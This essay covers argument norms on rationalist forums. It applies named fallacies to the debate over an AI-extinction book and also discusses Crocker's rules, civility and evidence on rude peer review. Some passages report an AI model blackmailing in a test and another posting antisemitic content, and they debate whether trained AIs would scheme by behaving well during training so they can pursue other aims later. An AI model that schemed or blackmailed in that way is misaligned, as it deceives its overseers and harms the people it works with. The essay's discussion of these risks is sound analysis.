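How convincingly participants argued did not predict how much their views changed, so the effort of preparing the case may matter more than passing the test. Participants moved towards whichever side they had to defend, presumably even if that side was wrong, so the shift isn't clearly an improvement. It would improve calibration for people who started out overconfident but worsen it for those who started out right for good reasons.

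Fair restatement doesn't seem to win over an audience. Younis ran three experiments, each with 200 people, who read exchanges between two speakers about which charity to support. The second speaker restated the first one's case accurately, distorted it or ignored it, and then gave the same argument for the other charity in every version. Distortion lowered the speaker's ratings on seven-point scales, by about 0.4 points for trustworthiness and 0.7 for reasonableness. Accurate restatement earned no more trust than ignoring the other side, and none of the three approaches was more persuasive than the others. But forum authors normally rebut the case they restate, and these speakers never did. The participants were also bystanders, whereas Dennett expected the benefit to come from the opponent, who feels understood and may then listen.

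Researchers could test Caplan's claim directly by giving his chat-room test to forecasters who already have scored records and checking whether those who fool more of their opponents also have better Brier scores.

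## Names for bad arguments in disputes over AI risk

LessWrong regulars have names for many kinds of bad argument. Several come from posts by Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, one from a philosopher's attack on postmodernism, and one from C. S. Lewis. Here are eight of them.

| Name | What the accused did | What the accuser must show |
|---|---|---|
| Motte-and-bailey | Made a bold claim, retreated to a modest one when criticised, then returned to the bold one | Both claims, and movement between them |
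| Isolated demand for rigor | Held a claim they dislike to a standard they don't apply elsewhere | A comparable claim that the accused accepts on weaker grounds |
| Proving too much | Used an argument that would also establish something false | The same steps leading to the false conclusion, with no important premise missing |
| Fully general counterargument | Raised an objection that could dismiss any conclusion | That it works equally well against the opposite conclusion |
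| Applause light | Said something that invites approval but conveys almost no information | That hardly anyone would assert the opposite, and that no details follow |
| Privileging the hypothesis | Singled out an improbable idea without evidence for it | That it was improbable to begin with, and that nothing offered favours it over its rivals |
| Reference class tennis | Picked one set of past cases out of many and used it to close the discussion | That other sets were available, that the new case differs more from the old ones than they do from one another, and that the accused tried to stop the argument |
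| Bulverism | Explained why an opponent holds a view instead of showing that it is wrong | That the accused gave no separate argument against the view |

The last column takes more work than the others. People also make these accusations without using the names, as in several of the disputes below.

### Two claims and two standards

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named the motte-and-bailey after a kind of medieval castle. The bailey is pleasant land that is hard to defend, and the motte is a dank stone tower where its owners sit out an attack. For example, a speaker makes the radical-sounding claim that "morality is socially constructed" and, when challenged, explains that "morality" here means people's beliefs about right and wrong, which obviously depend on society. Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) helped popularise the term.

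On the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Shackel insists that a motte-and-bailey is a doctrine, not a fallacy. A fallacy is a faulty argument that somebody has to make, while a doctrine is a body of claims that many people can share, some of whom may push the bold version while others defend the modest one. Shackel thinks critics can fairly accuse such a group of holding a motte-and-bailey doctrine. But every large movement has moderates and radicals, so the accuser should also show that both hold the same doctrine.

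*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very unlike ours, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Its online appendix lists misbehaviour by existing models, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test and antisemitic posts by Grok. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs, attacked the book in a long essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They accept that AI poses specific risks, but see "a huge difference" between that and near-certain extinction.

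In Shackel's terms, these critics accuse the book of arguing "Motte, therefore Bailey", though they don't use the name. They are right that the two claims are far apart. But a motte-and-bailey also requires retreating to the modest claim when challenged, and Yudkowsky and Soares put the bold claim in their title. They make clear that they would not be satisfied if readers agreed only that chatbots sometimes misbehave. At worst, they have argued badly from the modest claim to the bold one.

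An isolated demand for rigor holds one claim to a stricter standard than others. In Slate Star Codex's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), Alexander imagines the philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle rustler. He tells ranchers that nothing stays the same over time, so the cow he took isn't the one they owned, but he still expects his bank to treat the money he deposited as his. Alexander also describes an official who rejects a series of studies that support the minimum wage, including a randomised trial across whole countries, then accepts a statistically insignificant result from six restaurants in Ohio as proof that the policy is harmful. Each objection to the earlier studies was reasonable, so the fault is visible only when they are compared with the evidence the official accepted. A statistician who is equally strict about everything isn't making an isolated demand for rigor.

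Defenders of the book made a similar complaint about Barnett and colleagues, who had written that its main chapter contains "effectively zero empirical research". One EA Forum commenter replied that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The commenter added that when researchers do produce such behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial.

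Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, which is an ordinary thing to ask of a theory. Asking for an existing hostile superintelligence would be unfair, but they don't do that. Their own claim that companies can keep correcting AI's faults as it grows more powerful is easier to criticize. They have evidence for today's models, since chatbots became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. For the dangerous stage between these models and superintelligence, they rely on comparisons with Microsoft and with genetically enhanced humans, who don't exist. Yet they reject the book's comparison with dragons partly because dragons don't exist, so the complaint is fair on this point.

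The EA Forum post *Beware of non evidence based argumentation* (2026) also criticises "AI 2027", calling it a science fiction story supported by faulty models. To justify accusing the post's author of isolated rigor, a defender of "AI 2027" would have to find a forecast of slow progress that the author accepts on equally weak models.

### Arguments that work too well

The idea that an argument can prove too much is centuries old, though Alexander made the phrase familiar on the forums. Anselm argued that God must exist because God is the greatest conceivable being, and the monk Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove that a perfect island exists.

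One argument for expecting AIs to "scheme", or behave well during training so that they can pursue other aims later, is that far more goals would lead an AI to scheme than would not, so training will probably produce a schemer. Two sceptics, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that far more functions fit a network's training data but fail on new data than succeed on both. By the same reasoning, neural networks should never work on new data, but they do.

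Defenders replied that one shouldn't count every function as equally likely, because training finds some much more easily than others. Belrose and Pope's objection succeeds against a plain count of possibilities, so this reply rescues the argument only by changing it. The question is now whether training favours scheming, which we can't answer by counting.

LessWrong's *Fully general counterargument* describes a related fault, an objection that can be used against any view. Its example is "you're just saying that because you're exhibiting X bias", which can be said to anyone because everyone has biases. Barnett and colleagues come close to accusing Yudkowsky and Soares of this when they complain that the two have always found new evidence compatible with their theory. But Yudkowsky and Soares discount chatbots' friendliness in their book because companies trained the chatbots to be friendly.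 That reason wouldn't apply to friendliness nobody had trained for, so the objection isn't fully general.

### Claims without support

Yudkowsky coined "applause light" in 2007, after a conference speaker called for "democratic, multinational" development of AI. His test is to reverse a statement. "We should not balance the risks and opportunities of AI" sounds absurd, so the original probably tells the audience nothing. When Yudkowsky asked what kind of democratic process he had in mind, the speaker mentioned the Human Genome Project but couldn't explain how rival groups would settle their conflicts. The accusation is only half right, because "multinational" has a sensible opposite. Many people would prefer their own country to build advanced AI alone.

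Yudkowsky illustrates privileging the hypothesis with a detective who has no clues to a murder in a city of a million people but suggests investigating one particular resident. Narrowing a million suspects to one takes about 20 halvings, so most of the work of solving the case is finding a reason to name that person at all. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky lists privileging the hypothesis among the few faults that justify walking away from an argument.

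Sceptics can use the same idea against him. Barnett and colleagues say that today's AIs could all be hiding murderous motives, but that this is implausible without specific evidence. Whether they are right depends on how probable such motives were to begin with. A detective knows that nearly all residents are innocent, but there is no similar population of superintelligent AIs from which to estimate that probability.

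### Explaining the opponent

C. S. Lewis invented a character named Ezekiel Bulver, who as a small boy heard his father make a point about the sides of a triangle and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that instead of refuting people, he could assume they were wrong and explain how they came to be so silly.

Both sides of the dispute over the book came close to Bulverism. Barnett and colleagues call its method "more theology than science". On its own, that would be Bulverism, but it follows several sections of argument, and they warn readers that it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares simply as religious leaders. In a LessWrong thread about the essay, one commenter said that Mechanize's founders had argued elsewhere that technology's course is already determined, and that they did so to free themselves of moral obligations. The commenter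 offered this as a reason not to spend time engaging deeply with their work, rather than as a rebuttal, but it still gives other readers no evidence about whether the essay was right.

### Cookies at the office

The most interesting exchange over the book concerns what a chatbot's friendliness shows. Yudkowsky and Soares think it reveals very little about the AI's real goals. Their argument has four steps:

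1. Companies trained the models repeatedly until they said friendly things.
2. After such training, an AI with any of many different goals would say friendly things.
3. Friendly talk is therefore weak evidence of a friendly goal.
4. Most of the goals that fit would lead to disaster if a very powerful AI pursued them.

Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say this about anybody. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or planning to poison everyone. Many goals could lead a person to share cookies, and perhaps most of them aren't generous, but no sensible person refuses the cookies for that reason. Barnett and colleagues are accusing the argument of proving too much, although they don't use that term.

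The cookie argument must contain the same steps to succeed, and it lacks the first, because nobody trained the colleague by rewarding whatever behaviour looked generous. Yudkowsky and Soares give the same answer in the passage the essay quotes, where they say that the model "was trained over and over and over until it said that sort of thing".

Suppose one colleague in a million is a poisoner, and that poisoners and generous people are equally likely to bring cookies. After you see the cookies, the chance of poison is still one in a million, and you eat them because you already knew that poisoners are rare. In the same way, if friendly and unfriendly AIs would talk equally nicely after training, nice talk shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether an AI is friendly. The objection to the third step therefore fails.

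It does better against the fourth. A list of possible goals doesn't show how likely each one is, and one could indeed make the colleague look dangerous by counting goals. To get from "most possible goals are bad" to "the AI will probably have a bad goal", Yudkowsky and Soares need another argument, and they use an analogy with evolution. They say that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would love ice cream, and that the results of training an AI are just as hard to predict.

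Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, whereas AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child. Someone raised in a culture where everyone thinks it is wrong to lend money at interest will probably think so too. A LessWrong commenter objected that precise control doesn't help if many different sets of values fit the same training data. The cookie example doesn't settle this central disagreement.

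Barnett and colleagues could instead have objected that the book treats friendly behaviour as almost worthless evidence but cites blackmail and cheating in its favour. This can be legitimate, because misbehaviour that appears despite training against it may be more revealing than good behaviour. But under the rule about expected evidence, anyone who counts the misbehaviour in favour of their view must accept that a clean record would have counted against it. Suppose such misbehaviour had a 90% chance of appearing by now if AIs have alien drives, and a 60% chance if they don't. Seeing it multiplies the odds of alien drives by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Not seeing it would have multiplied them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, so a clean record would have been stronger evidence than the misbehaviour is. Another LessWrong commenter was fairly sure that Yudkowsky and Soares would have held the same view without any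 of these examples, in which case the examples aren't among their reasons for it.

### Hanson's growth modes

In the other case, from 2010, Yudkowsky was the accuser. Taking an *outside view* means predicting from the record of similar cases, and taking an *inside view* means reasoning from the details of the case at hand. The outside view can work very well. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. Their predictions would have been more accurate if they had relied on that record instead of their plans.

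A LessWrong user called taw applied this to the idea that AI will soon transform the world, arguing that it belongs with all the other beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true. The economist Robin Hanson instead compared it with earlier eras of growth. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers doubled every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. From these rates, Hanson extrapolated to a new era in which the economy doubles every week or two.

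Yudkowsky used the name "reference class tennis" for disputes in which each side argues from its own choice of precedent. He wrote that he could join in by grouping self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence, and conclude that anyone who expects continuity will look foolish. Whatever happens, somebody will be able to say that it resembled their favourite precedent. He preferred to reason about causes and make only vague predictions.

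The first part of the definition fits, since three people had chosen three sets of cases. The second part is harder to apply. Yudkowsky later restated it as a rule that an argument is only an analogy if the new case differs more from the old ones than they differ from one another. Students' essays pass this test easily. But brains, farms and factories are so unlike one another that self-improving AI might not differ from them much more than they differ from each other. The rule therefore makes a varied set of cases harder to fault than a set of similar ones, although the varied set is a worse basis for a forecast. The rule should also require that the old cases resemble one another.

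The third part concerns whether the accused tried to end the discussion. Hanson had written that people always find reasons why their case is an exception, partly because insiders like to show off what they know. He had also recommended "a wary open mind". He told Yudkowsky that the accusation was unfair, because he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments and had kept doing so long after the post. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to halt debate, but maintained that he had in this post. Another reader pointed out that Hanson had only predicted that arguments of a certain kind would be weak, which isn't the same as refusing to hear them.

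Hanson was right about this. The accusation of reference class tennis holds against taw, who wanted to dismiss the idea out of hand, but against Hanson it is only a complaint about the tone of one post. We also can't use it to judge who had the better forecast. Hanson and Yudkowsky each suggested something that would have been more useful than arguing over who was guilty of it. Hanson suggested comparing how well people had done in the past with abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky suggested listing the historical events without any labels and asking how much we can learn from them about AI.

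When readers argued about track records, one cited fears of running out of coal in the 1890s and food in the 1960s, two cases in which the long trend of economic growth proved the better guide. Yudkowsky offered powered flight, nuclear weapons and the internet as counterexamples. Each chose examples that supported his side, and neither had a systematic record of which method works better over 20 years.

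### What a name is good for

Names for bad arguments save others the slow work of describing them again. Shackel observes that there are indefinitely many ways to cheat in an argument and that most are hard to pin down. Once he had described the motte-and-bailey, other people could recognise it in politics and religion without repeating his analysis of postmodernism. A clearly defined name also lets both sides check whether an accusation is fair. Readers can clear Hanson of playing reference class tennis because Yudkowsky defined the term.

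But using one of these names is also an accusation. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky argued that advanced AI might be a tool that gives advice, as Google Maps suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Yudkowsky accused him of reference class tennis. Karnofsky replied that the two of them seemed to have different views about how best to do it. He had apparently taken the phrase as a slightly odd name for a legitimate method and missed the accusation. Karnofsky had studied Yudkowsky's work closely, so newcomers are likely to miss it too. One LessWrong user then noticed that, under Yudkowsky's definition, only people who are reasoning badly can be playing. Anyone who accuses an opponent of playing is therefore claiming that the opponent is reasoning badly, and still has to show this.

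In a comment on LessWrong's *List of fully general counterarguments*, a user recalls being told, "you're just repeating a lot of the talking points on the other side." The user called this a fully general counterargument, and the other person replied that calling something a fully general counterargument was probably one too. By then neither was discussing the original subject. An author can avoid this by describing the flaw instead of naming it, as in "You accept that forecast on weaker evidence than this one. Why?" The other person can answer that question, and people who don't know the jargon can follow it.

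### Knowing about biases

Yudkowsky has warned that research on overconfidence is "dangerous knowledge", because people are tempted to apply it only to their opponents. Someone who learns that experts are often wrong, but remembers this only when an expert disagrees with them, becomes harder to persuade and would have been better off never hearing of the research. He adds that any true but unwelcome idea will seem to fit some psychological error. He advises refuting an opponent's factual mistakes first and, if there aren't any, forgetting the psychology.

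He also thinks some accusations do less harm than others. A critic who accuses a forecaster of the conjunction fallacy (judging a detailed story more probable than a simpler one that it includes) has to list the details that make the story improbable. Readers can check that list, but they have nothing to check if the critic calls the forecaster immature instead.

Accusations of bias are particularly easy to make because the same person can be accused of opposite biases. In an essay recorded for the SSC Podcast (2019), Alexander notes that a critic could call him biased towards conservatism, as a well-off straight white man, or towards liberalism, as an atheist psychiatrist in San Francisco. *Comparative bias*, an EA Forum post, lists biases that would make existential risk look large to a LessWrong reader and others that would make it look small. The post favours comparing the strength of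 these biases, since otherwise nobody can tell their net effect. Yudkowsky's list of reasons why so few people work on existential risks, which includes films in which somebody always saves the world, covers only biases that would make the danger look small.

Research on training gives mixed results. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer to a factual question. The answers were outside the ranges 34% of the time. After feedback and a lesson on calibration, that dropped to 19%, still far above the 2% expected from well-calibrated people. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments on games that teach players to spot manipulative techniques in the news. Players became more likely to call headlines false, including true ones, but were no better at telling the two apart.

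Training people to spot fallacies could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a thread contains three bad arguments and seven good ones. Before a course on fallacies, a reader objects to two of the bad arguments and one of the good ones, judging eight of the ten correctly. Afterward, the reader objects to all three bad arguments and four of the good ones, judging only six correctly. Having caught one more bad argument, the reader probably feels much sharper. Alpert and Raiffa's subjects at least saw the right answers, whereas someone who calls an argument a "motte-and-bailey" on a forum may get no feedback except upvotes from people who already agreed.

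## Bluntness, civility and Crocker's rules

Accusing someone of bad reasoning is rude even when the accusation is fair, so polite critics may keep useful objections to themselves. Some rationalists try to get round this by declaring *Crocker's rules*. This gives other people permission to be as blunt as they like with the person declaring the rules, who accepts the blame for taking offence.

Someone who declares Crocker's rules gives up their own claim to politeness. They still owe others the usual courtesy, and nobody has to be rude to them.

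### What the rules allow

Crocker's rules are named after Lee Daniel Crocker, a programmer and early contributor to Wikipedia. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Crocker's Rules*, explained the idea to the Extropians mailing list, a group of enthusiasts for future technology. He told other people they could say whatever they wanted to him, and "if I take offense, it's my fault", but he didn't claim the same right toward them. His motive was selfish, since he would hear unpleasant truths sooner and in fewer words.

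Within the hour, the cryptographer Hal Finney (1999) had misread Crocker's rules as permission to be rude to others. He objected that people who followed the rules would constantly offend everyone who didn't. Yudkowsky replied that the rules are about "what you read, not what you write". When another subscriber concluded that they work only if both sides agree to them, Yudkowsky answered that anyone could be rude to him whether or not they followed the rules themselves.

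Crocker (1999) wrote that he tried not to give offence, but that some listeners are so fragile that they "stifle communication altogether". In a later message he described a scale from 1, where speakers must apologise for every offence, however slight, to 10, where they may be as inflammatory as they like and listeners have to put up with it. He placed society at 4 or 5 and himself at 8 or 9, so even he didn't think speakers should have complete freedom. He also suspected that most offence arises when reasonable speakers meet bad listeners, but he offered no evidence for this, and critics have a motive to believe it.

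The rules also limit what a listener gives up. Yudkowsky explained the next day that listeners can no longer object to a message because it is offensive, but they can still object because it is spam or off topic.

The common misuse of Crocker's rules is for the critic to invoke them, as in "Crocker's rules: this post is a waste of everyone's time." Only the person being criticized can waive the right to politeness. If the author has not done so, the phrase only shows that the critic knew the remark was rude. In a comment thread under *Too many lords, not enough stewards* (2018) on LWN, a news site for Linux programmers, one reader worried that the rules, taken to extremes, imply that people may be as offensive as they like. Another replied that this distorted them "beyond recognition" and quoted the original wording.

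Crocker's rules can cause problems even when people use them correctly. Yudkowsky later wrote that the rules hadn't caught on. He thought this might be because a listener can't easily tell whether a harsh critic is accepting the invitation to be blunt or is really hostile, which would be useful to know. Bystanders may also think badly of the critic, even if the listener has agreed to bluntness. Most readers of a public forum are bystanders, and a post may have a coauthor who never agreed to the rules.

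The blogger Ben Kuhn avoided most of these problems in *I declare Crocker’s Rules today* by inviting blunt feedback through a form that closed after a few days. Critics knew he wanted it, and other people didn't have to see it. The LessWrong post *Crocker’s Rules: How far to take it?* asks whether people who declare the rules for longer lose status or find the insults unbearable. Its author had looked for good or bad results from any test and found none.

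### Padding, civility and two cultures

Some LessWrong users think critics shouldn't have to soften what they say. Davis, who defended steelmanning, argues that if a commenter writes "that's wrong, because Y", a request for more curiosity and kindness doesn't bear on whether Y is true. Davis admits to sometimes avoiding the site for fear of an upsetting reply, but considers this a personal problem that other users shouldn't have to solve. Softening criticism can also be dishonest. In an argument about how to criticise people who promote poor vegan diets, one user rejected a softened draft because it praised the good intentions of everyone involved, and the user didn't believe they all had good intentions.

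Defenders of civility also oppose false praise. Bensinger wants people to be "nicer and also ruder", meaning friendlier to one another and less apologetic about their opinions. He thinks faking warmth is a mistake, and says he doesn't know how to get the balance right. Scott Alexander's distinction between symmetric and asymmetric weapons gives another reason for civility. A symmetric weapon works equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong, while an asymmetric one, such as a sound argument, works better for people who are right. Ridicule is symmetric by this test, so a forum that discourages it gives up little that would help it find the truth.

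Ruby Bloom, who has worked on the LessWrong team, thinks both sides describe something real. *Conversational Cultures* (2018) distinguishes *combat culture* from *nurture culture*. In a combat culture, people attack one another's ideas directly without anyone taking it as a threat or a sign of contempt. In a nurture culture, people show goodwill when they disagree, so that others feel safe enough to think aloud. The same sentence can therefore mean different things in the two cultures.

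Bloom's example of combat comes from the memoirs of Daniel Ellsberg, who joined the RAND research institute as a young man. At an early meeting, where his job was to take notes, he offered an opinion. The strategist Herman Kahn looked at him and said, "You're absolutely wrong." Ellsberg felt a warm glow and thought, "I've found a home." He had learned to argue like this on a student newspaper, though, and a note-taker without that training might have stopped offering opinions.

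According to Bloom, combat culture saves time only because the people involved have already built trust. Old friends have done this, and mathematics and philosophy departments have made it normal for everyone to be wrong, but strangers on a forum have neither that trust nor that norm. Bloom also insists that a place where people feel threatened doesn't have a real combat culture. This makes the idea hard to test, because the definition excludes every failure. Defenders of a harsh forum therefore can't cite the benefits of combat culture until they have shown that the people under attack don't mind.

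In *Combat vs Nurture & Meta-Contrarianism*, Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, describes another kind of conversation, in which nobody has to defend a side and people offer evidence for and against several possibilities, including ones they don't favour. This suits early research, when there may be no settled position to attack or support.

### One comment in three forms

To illustrate nurture, Bloom invents a nervous analyst who assumes in a presentation that sales growth will level off. In one version, a manager says she hadn't assumed this but could see it being true, and suggests exploring what would follow. In the other, the manager says it would be very surprising, "so that must be wrong." The first reply is much kinder, but the two managers also hold different opinions, so the example isn't a fair test of whether manner can change without changing content.

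Suppose a critic leaves this comment on the invented post about AI reasoning:

> This is worthless. Only one of your two experiments shows what you claim, and it used small models, which barely reason in writing. You have obviously never trained a large model. Nobody should take the 70% seriously.

Here is a civil version:

> I don't think these experiments support the forecast. Only one of the two shows the effect, and it used small models, which barely reason in writing. I'd ask someone who trains large models before building on the forecast, since they could check this quickly. Until then I would give the 70% no weight.

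The polite version keeps both objections to the experiments almost word for word, along with the verdict on the 70%. "Worthless" goes further than "don't support the forecast" because it also dismisses the rest of the post. The critic gave no reason for that broader judgment, and a critic who had one could state it politely.

The civil version turns the remark about never having trained a large model into advice. This is more useful to the author, but other readers no longer learn that the inexperience shows. The critic could restore this by writing, "The post reads as if you haven't trained one. Have you?" The civil version also removes the critic's contempt. Knowing about the contempt might help readers allow for bias, but it has no bearing on whether training makes models' reasoning harder to follow. The civil version is 15 words longer.

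Opponents of padding usually have something like this in mind:

> Really interesting post! I wonder whether it might be worth looking at how this plays out in larger models?

They are right about this version. Out of politeness, the critic has hedged away the failed experiment and the verdict, both of which the civil version kept, and the author could reasonably conclude that the critic liked the post.

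Some criticism is harder to separate from the person. "You have misquoted your sources in three posts running" contains no insult, but it will be unpleasant to read however the critic words it.

### Does all strong criticism lower status?

Wei Dai, a veteran LessWrong writer, thinks strong criticism can hardly avoid giving offence, because offence is about status. He argues that showing somebody has published a serious mistake implies that they deserve less respect. During the dispute over a blunt commenter whom LessWrong later banned, he asked whether anyone had managed to rewrite one of the disputed comments to be just as strong without offending its target, and he expected that nobody could.

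Oliver Habryka replied that status has more than one dimension, and that people can attack an idea while treating its author with basic dignity. Another user thought that critics who believe clarity requires cruelty lack a skill.

Wei Dai and his critics can both be right, because criticism can lower an author's standing in two ways. Suppose readers see a 50% chance that an author is careful, and that careful authors make a certain kind of mistake in 5% of their posts while careless ones make it in 20%. When a critic reveals such a mistake, the probability that the author is careful falls from 50% to 20%. The mistake itself causes this loss, so a critic can prevent it only by hiding the mistake. Words such as "worthless" may lower the author's standing further without giving readers any more evidence, and a skilled critic can avoid this second loss.

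How much a mistake hurts an author's reputation depends on how common such mistakes are among good authors. Suppose careful authors made the mistake in 30% of their posts and careless ones in 40%. A reader who thought an author 50% likely to be careful would lower that only to 43% after seeing the mistake. This may be why mathematicians can be so direct with one another. If respected people on a forum often admit mistakes, criticism there can become less painful without becoming less blunt.

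### Evidence from science and other websites

Some of the anonymous criticism that scientists receive from journal reviewers is vicious. Silbiger and Stubler surveyed 1,106 scientists in 46 countries for *Unprofessional peer reviews disproportionately harm underrepresented groups in STEM* (2019). They defined a comment as unprofessional if it was cruel, aimed at the author instead of the work, relied on personal opinion instead of evidence, or contained no constructive criticism. They told respondents that frank and even harsh reviews didn't count. Fifty-eight percent of respondents had received at least one unprofessional review, and 70% of those had received several.

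White men, men of colour, white women and women of colour were about equally likely to report such a review. (The two groups of women include the few non-binary respondents.) But they differed in how much they said it affected them. An estimated 40% of white men said it hadn't made them doubt their scientific ability at all, compared with 30% of men of colour, 23% of women of colour and 20% of white women. Women of colour were the most likely to say it had greatly delayed their careers, at 20%.

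Respondents chose to take part, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to do so. They also judged the effects on themselves, so the survey can't show that rude reviews slowed anyone's career. But if its findings about who loses confidence are right, a harsh forum filters out weak ideas but also filters people by how they react to insults, which is a poor guide to whether they are right.

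Gerwing and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying professionalism in peer review*, examined 1,491 sets of reviewers' comments on papers in ecology, evolution and behavioural medicine. They found unprofessional remarks in 179 sets (12%) and incomplete, inaccurate or unsupported criticism in 611 (41%). At the 12% rate, an author who received seven independent reviews would have a 59% chance of getting at least one unprofessional remark, so the survey's 58% isn't surprising.

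The rude reviews contained faulty criticism more often than the others, so they don't support the idea that rudeness goes with frank and careful criticism. The published totals imply that 149 of the 179 rude sets of reviewer comments (83%) also contained faulty criticism, compared with 35% of the rest. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because longer reviews have more room for both faults, and one person coded most sets for both, so an insult could have made the criticism around it look weaker. Some remarks also count as both, such as "analysis was bad and made me forget what I already knew about ANOVA", which is an insult and an unsupported claim.

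Rudeness was also concentrated. Of the six scientists who supplied reviews of their own work, one had received nearly twice as high a share of rude reviews as any of the others, and four manuscripts accounted for the excess. Reviewers who were rude once were often rude again in the next round. A newcomer's impression of a forum might likewise depend on one or two persistent commenters.

*Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* reports that editors tend to be less active after receiving toxic comments from other users. This may be partly because editors who get into bitter disputes are already close to giving up. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* finds that people who saw a discussion as respectful and constructive were more likely to comment. The researchers also posted messages encouraging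 civility, but participants were already so polite that the messages had little to improve.

Nobody appears to have surveyed the people who stay away from alignment forums, so the evidence about them is anecdotal. After the ban, a former LessWrong reader wrote that fear of the blunt commenter was perhaps an eighth of the reason they had drifted away, and that most of the rest was the effort of learning all the concepts. Another user said they knew many people with valuable things to say who found the site too intimidating to post on. But the ban also led a regular contributor to announce that they were leaving in protest, and others said that the banned critic had often been the only person to point out that a popular post made no sense.

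### Objections to the foundations

Criticising an entire research programme is especially difficult on the Alignment Forum. Its members work on rival approaches, and many think the others' can't succeed. For example, some researchers want an AI to learn what people value by watching and cooperating with them. A critic might believe that no such system would reliably let people correct it or switch it off. If the critic is right, every paper on the approach has the same flaw, however good its mathematics.

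A critic may spend months working out an objection and then state it in one line, such as "This won't give you a system you can switch off." Someone who only skimmed the abstract could write the same line. If one in ten such comments comes from a critic with a worked-out argument, and an author needs two hours to investigate each comment, checking all ten to find the one serious objection would take 20 hours. Most authors will sensibly ignore all ten, including the one that should have made them change direction.

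A polite one-line dismissal is as uninformative as a blunt one. The critic has to supply the missing steps, and there may be many if the two researchers disagree about what kind of reasoning the problem needs. In one case, a brief, dismissive comment about a debate among AI researchers was moved off the Alignment Forum, so that only LessWrong readers could see it. One member explained the move by saying that pointing at a foundational obstacle can look like low-effort criticism, and that if everyone did it under every post they disagreed with, researchers with different approaches couldn't share a forum. The original commenter agreed with the move and said the comment had reached the Alignment Forum by accident.

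The member proposed a separate place for discussing the obstacles to each approach in depth. A critic could write the full argument there once and then leave a short comment under later posts: "This assumes that the system will let you switch it off. I argued here that it won't. Does your new result change that?" The link shows that the critic has argued the point in full, and an author who has already answered it can link to the answer.

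But Wei Dai doubts that the rewards are sufficient for people to write out their criticisms at length. People may reread a good new idea for years and remember who had it. If a comment refutes a post, readers forget both, and a critic who is wrong leaves an embarrassing comment under a popular post. He therefore finds it more sensible to ask a quick clarifying question than to write a long critique, and expects that a forum which discourages low-effort criticism will get less criticism rather than better criticism.

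Habryka disagrees, and encourages critics to expand their best comments into posts. His example is Paul Christiano's list of agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky, which became the second most upvoted post in LessWrong's history. But Christiano was already one of the best-known researchers in the field, so readers had good reason to expect his objections to be worth reading. An unknown critic with an equally good argument first has to persuade people to read it.

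## Written discourse guidelines and the LessWrong moderation disputes

Wei Dai and Habryka were arguing about critics because Habryka had just banned one, Said Achmiz. Achmiz had spent years asking LessWrong authors for definitions and examples, and had complained that outsiders can't interpret free-text epistemic statuses. Some members thought he kept the site honest, and others dreaded him. The ban raised the question of whether a forum can turn good habits of argument into rules. Two members had tried to write such habits down in early 2023.

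### Two lists

Duncan Sabien, who wrote CFAR's chapter on double crux, also wrote a list of discourse guidelines called *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*. Rob Bensinger liked it, but it didn't match his own idea of the basics, so he wrote *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* (2023). Together, the two lists present most of the forum's conventions as duties.

| Habit | Sabien | Bensinger |
|---|---|---|
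| Stating confidence | Estimate how confident you are and make it clear to others | Try to quantify your uncertainty to some degree |
| Making claims testable | Make claims clear and falsifiable, or admit that you aren't doing so | Point out ways to test a claim, and reward bets and advance predictions |
| Finding cruxes | No separate item | Focus on cruxes, or say that you are changing the subject |
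| Restating opponents | Separate what people said from what you think it implies, and let them rephrase or retract it | Paraphrase people's views and see whether they think you pass their ideological Turing test |
| Describing other minds | Hold yourself to the highest standard when you do this | Separate what people mean from what you infer about them |
| Treating opponents well | Behave as if they, too, are aiming for convergence on truth | Prefer civility and forgiveness, and reward people for updating |

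Neither list has an item on steelmanning, which Bensinger considers niche. Sabien mostly wants precision, especially about other people's words and motives. Bensinger says more about the social setting. He rules out threats and publishing people's private details. He also asks writers to make it easy for others to tell how honest they are being, for instance by saying when they would lie.

Sabien wrote his guidelines as commands, while Bensinger named most of his with nouns, such as "experience-owning" (presenting your impressions and wishes as your own). Bensinger thought "you violated the principle of experience-owning" would cause less bad feeling than "own your experience!!" He also wanted people to consider his ideas instead of obeying them.

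A habit that helps one person think can be a bad thing to require of everyone. One guideline on Sabien's list is to keep at least two hypotheses in mind. One reader pointed out that this suits a conversation between people with similar knowledge of the subject. Someone who settled a question years ago and wrote a long essay on it shouldn't have to pretend to be undecided when a newcomer raises it.

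### One member's list or the site's law?

Another reader compared Sabien's list to a sign someone had put up in a shared garden without asking. Regulars would know they could ignore it, but newcomers would assume they had to obey. The reader would have preferred a sign that presented the norms as one person's suggestions and gave reasons for them. Someone else wanted a title like "Duncan's Guidelines for Discourse". LessWrong's moderators praised the list but said it wasn't site policy, and one didn't want its items to become rules for comments.

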